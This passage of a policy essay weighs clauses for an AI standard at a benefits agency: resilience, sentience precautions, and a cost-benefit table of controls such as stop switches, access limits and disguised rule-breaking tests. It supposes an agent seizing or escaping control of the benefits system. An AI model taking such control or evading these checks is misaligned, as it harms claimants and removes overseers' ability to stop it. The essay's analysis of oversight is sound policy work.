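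Institutional reform goes further. When critics say that slow clinical trials will hold back AI's benefits for medicine, Kapoor and colleagues ask whether the trials could be faster. A committee could similarly ask why the agency estimates fortnightly earnings from yearly tax records. If employers reported wages every fortnight, the agency would not need to average them. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, would also give the people whom AI affects a say in the rules, and claimants are the people most likely to ask why their earnings are being estimated.

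Others reach similar conclusions. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that American power, water and similar services are adopting AI faster than anyone can protect them against its risks. Koonin argues in a Hoover Institution working paper that international limits on AI would be very hard to verify, and that shaping its development and strengthening resilience is more realistic than preventing it.

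An agency that redesigns itself quickly may throw out a control it later needs. Neely (2026) grants this in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, but argues that doing nothing isn't neutral, because the tools arrive anyway and people then use them according to old habits. A deeper problem is that nobody recovers from a permanent loss of control. Resilience can still make such a loss less likely, because an AI agent that seizes a benefits system gains little power over a country that can pay its claimants by hand. Resilience would help much less against a system that could defeat every such defence at once. Kapoor and colleagues themselves treat alignment as one part of the portfolio.

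### Precautions about sentience

All four positions are about protecting people. If an AI system could suffer, people might also have to protect the system. How much that matters depends on how likely one thinks it is that the system is sentient, not on how likely one thinks a loss of control is.

In 2025, Patrick Butlin and Theodoros Lappas published five principles for organisations that study AI consciousness. Under these principles, research should aim to prevent the mistreatment of conscious AI and to understand its benefits and risks. Organisations should build conscious systems only if doing so serves those aims and they have ways to limit suffering. They should proceed in stages, with outside advice, and share what they learn unless it would help irresponsible people. They should also avoid overconfident claims about whether they can create or understand conscious AI.

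Some companies already take precautions. In May 2025 Anthropic published a welfare assessment of Claude Opus 4, in which researchers let the model choose between tasks and found that it tended to avoid harmful ones. A few months later the company allowed some models to end conversations with persistently abusive users. It has also promised to keep the parameters of its released models after retiring them. These steps take few resources, but the evidence behind them is weak. A model can avoid a task because of its training, without any feeling about it. Kim and colleagues found that researchers can also change what a model says about its own mind. The philosopher Shannon Vallor, whom Brookings cites, argues that language models have nothing like pain receptors and can only talk about pain.

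Pope Leo XIV raised a different objection in October 2026. He told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic World News' *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. For example, if the law treated a welfare office's AI agent as a person, officials could blame it for a false debt, even though it has no money to compensate the claimant and can't resign.

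This is a strong argument against personhood, but not against every precaution. Animal cruelty laws protect dogs, but owners are still responsible when their dogs bite a child. A standard could likewise forbid pointless mistreatment of AI systems and still hold the agency responsible for everything its agent does. A conflict would arise if concern for the agent made officials slower to stop it. Keeping a copy of the agent's parameters reduces that conflict, because officials can then stop the agent without destroying it.

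Most provisions about sentience belong in standards for developers and laboratories. The benefits standard needs only one such clause, barring the agent from telling claimants that it suffers or feels sorry for them. Nobody knows whether either claim is true, and a frightened claimant might not appeal a debt if she thought the appeal would hurt the agent.

### The benefits standard at 10 percent and at 0.1 percent

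The committee can now test how much its draft depends on the probability of disaster. Suppose it expects the standard to last ten years. If the agency lost control of its agent in that time, missed payments, stolen data and repairs would cost $2 billion. A member with a credence of 10 percent in this has an expected loss of $200 million, and a member with a credence of 0.1 percent has one of $2 million. Using invented figures for the costs and effects of seven clauses, in millions of dollars over the ten years, the priority formula gives these results:

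| Clause | Cost | Ordinary harm prevented | Share of loss-of-control risk removed | Total benefit at 10% | Total benefit at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial on old claims | 5 | 60 | 0% | 60 | 60 |
| A person checks every debt | 40 | 150 | 0% | 150 | 150 |
| Action log and incident reports | 8 | 20 | 5% | 30 | 20.1 |
| Stop switch and staff who can take over | 12 | 15 | 20% | 55 | 15.4 |
| Access only to records for the current claim | 3 | 6 | 20% | 46 | 6.4 |
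| Disguised tests for rule-breaking | 10 | 2 | 10% | 22 | 2.2 |
| Outside inspection of each new model | 15 | 1 | 10% | 21 | 1.2 |

The first five clauses are worth including at both credences, because ordinary faults alone justify them. The last two, the disguised tests and the inspection, are worth including only at the worried member's credence. The tests are justified above a credence of 4 percent and the inspection above 7 percent, so someone who puts the risk at 5 percent would keep the tests and drop the inspection.

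The order of work changes too. At 10 percent, the committee should write the limit on access first, because it gives the most benefit per dollar, about 15 to 1. At 0.1 percent, it drops to fourth, behind the trial on old claims, the check on debts and the log. The clauses that stay may also require less. Suppose a second, independent stop switch costs another $6 million and removes a further 10 percent of the risk. The worried member would value it at $20 million and the sceptic at $0.2 million, so the sceptic would require only one switch.

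These results depend as much on the size of the loss as on the credence. If the agent's escape could spread to banks and hospitals and cost $200 billion, the tests would be worthwhile at credences above 0.04 percent and the inspection at credences above 0.07 percent. The sceptic, at 0.1 percent, would then keep all seven clauses. Two members with the same credence can therefore vote differently if one imagines the escape ruining a welfare office and the other imagines it ruining the whole country.

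Who pays for a clause also matters. If the developer arranged one inspection of each new model for 100 customers, the agency's share of the cost would fall from $15 million to $150,000, far below the $1.2 million the inspection is worth to the sceptic. The committee could then drop the inspection from the agency's standard and require a certificate from the developer instead, as supporters of a separate tier propose. The disguised tests are harder to share, because an agent's opportunities to break the rules depend on the files, passwords and payment systems that each agency gives it.
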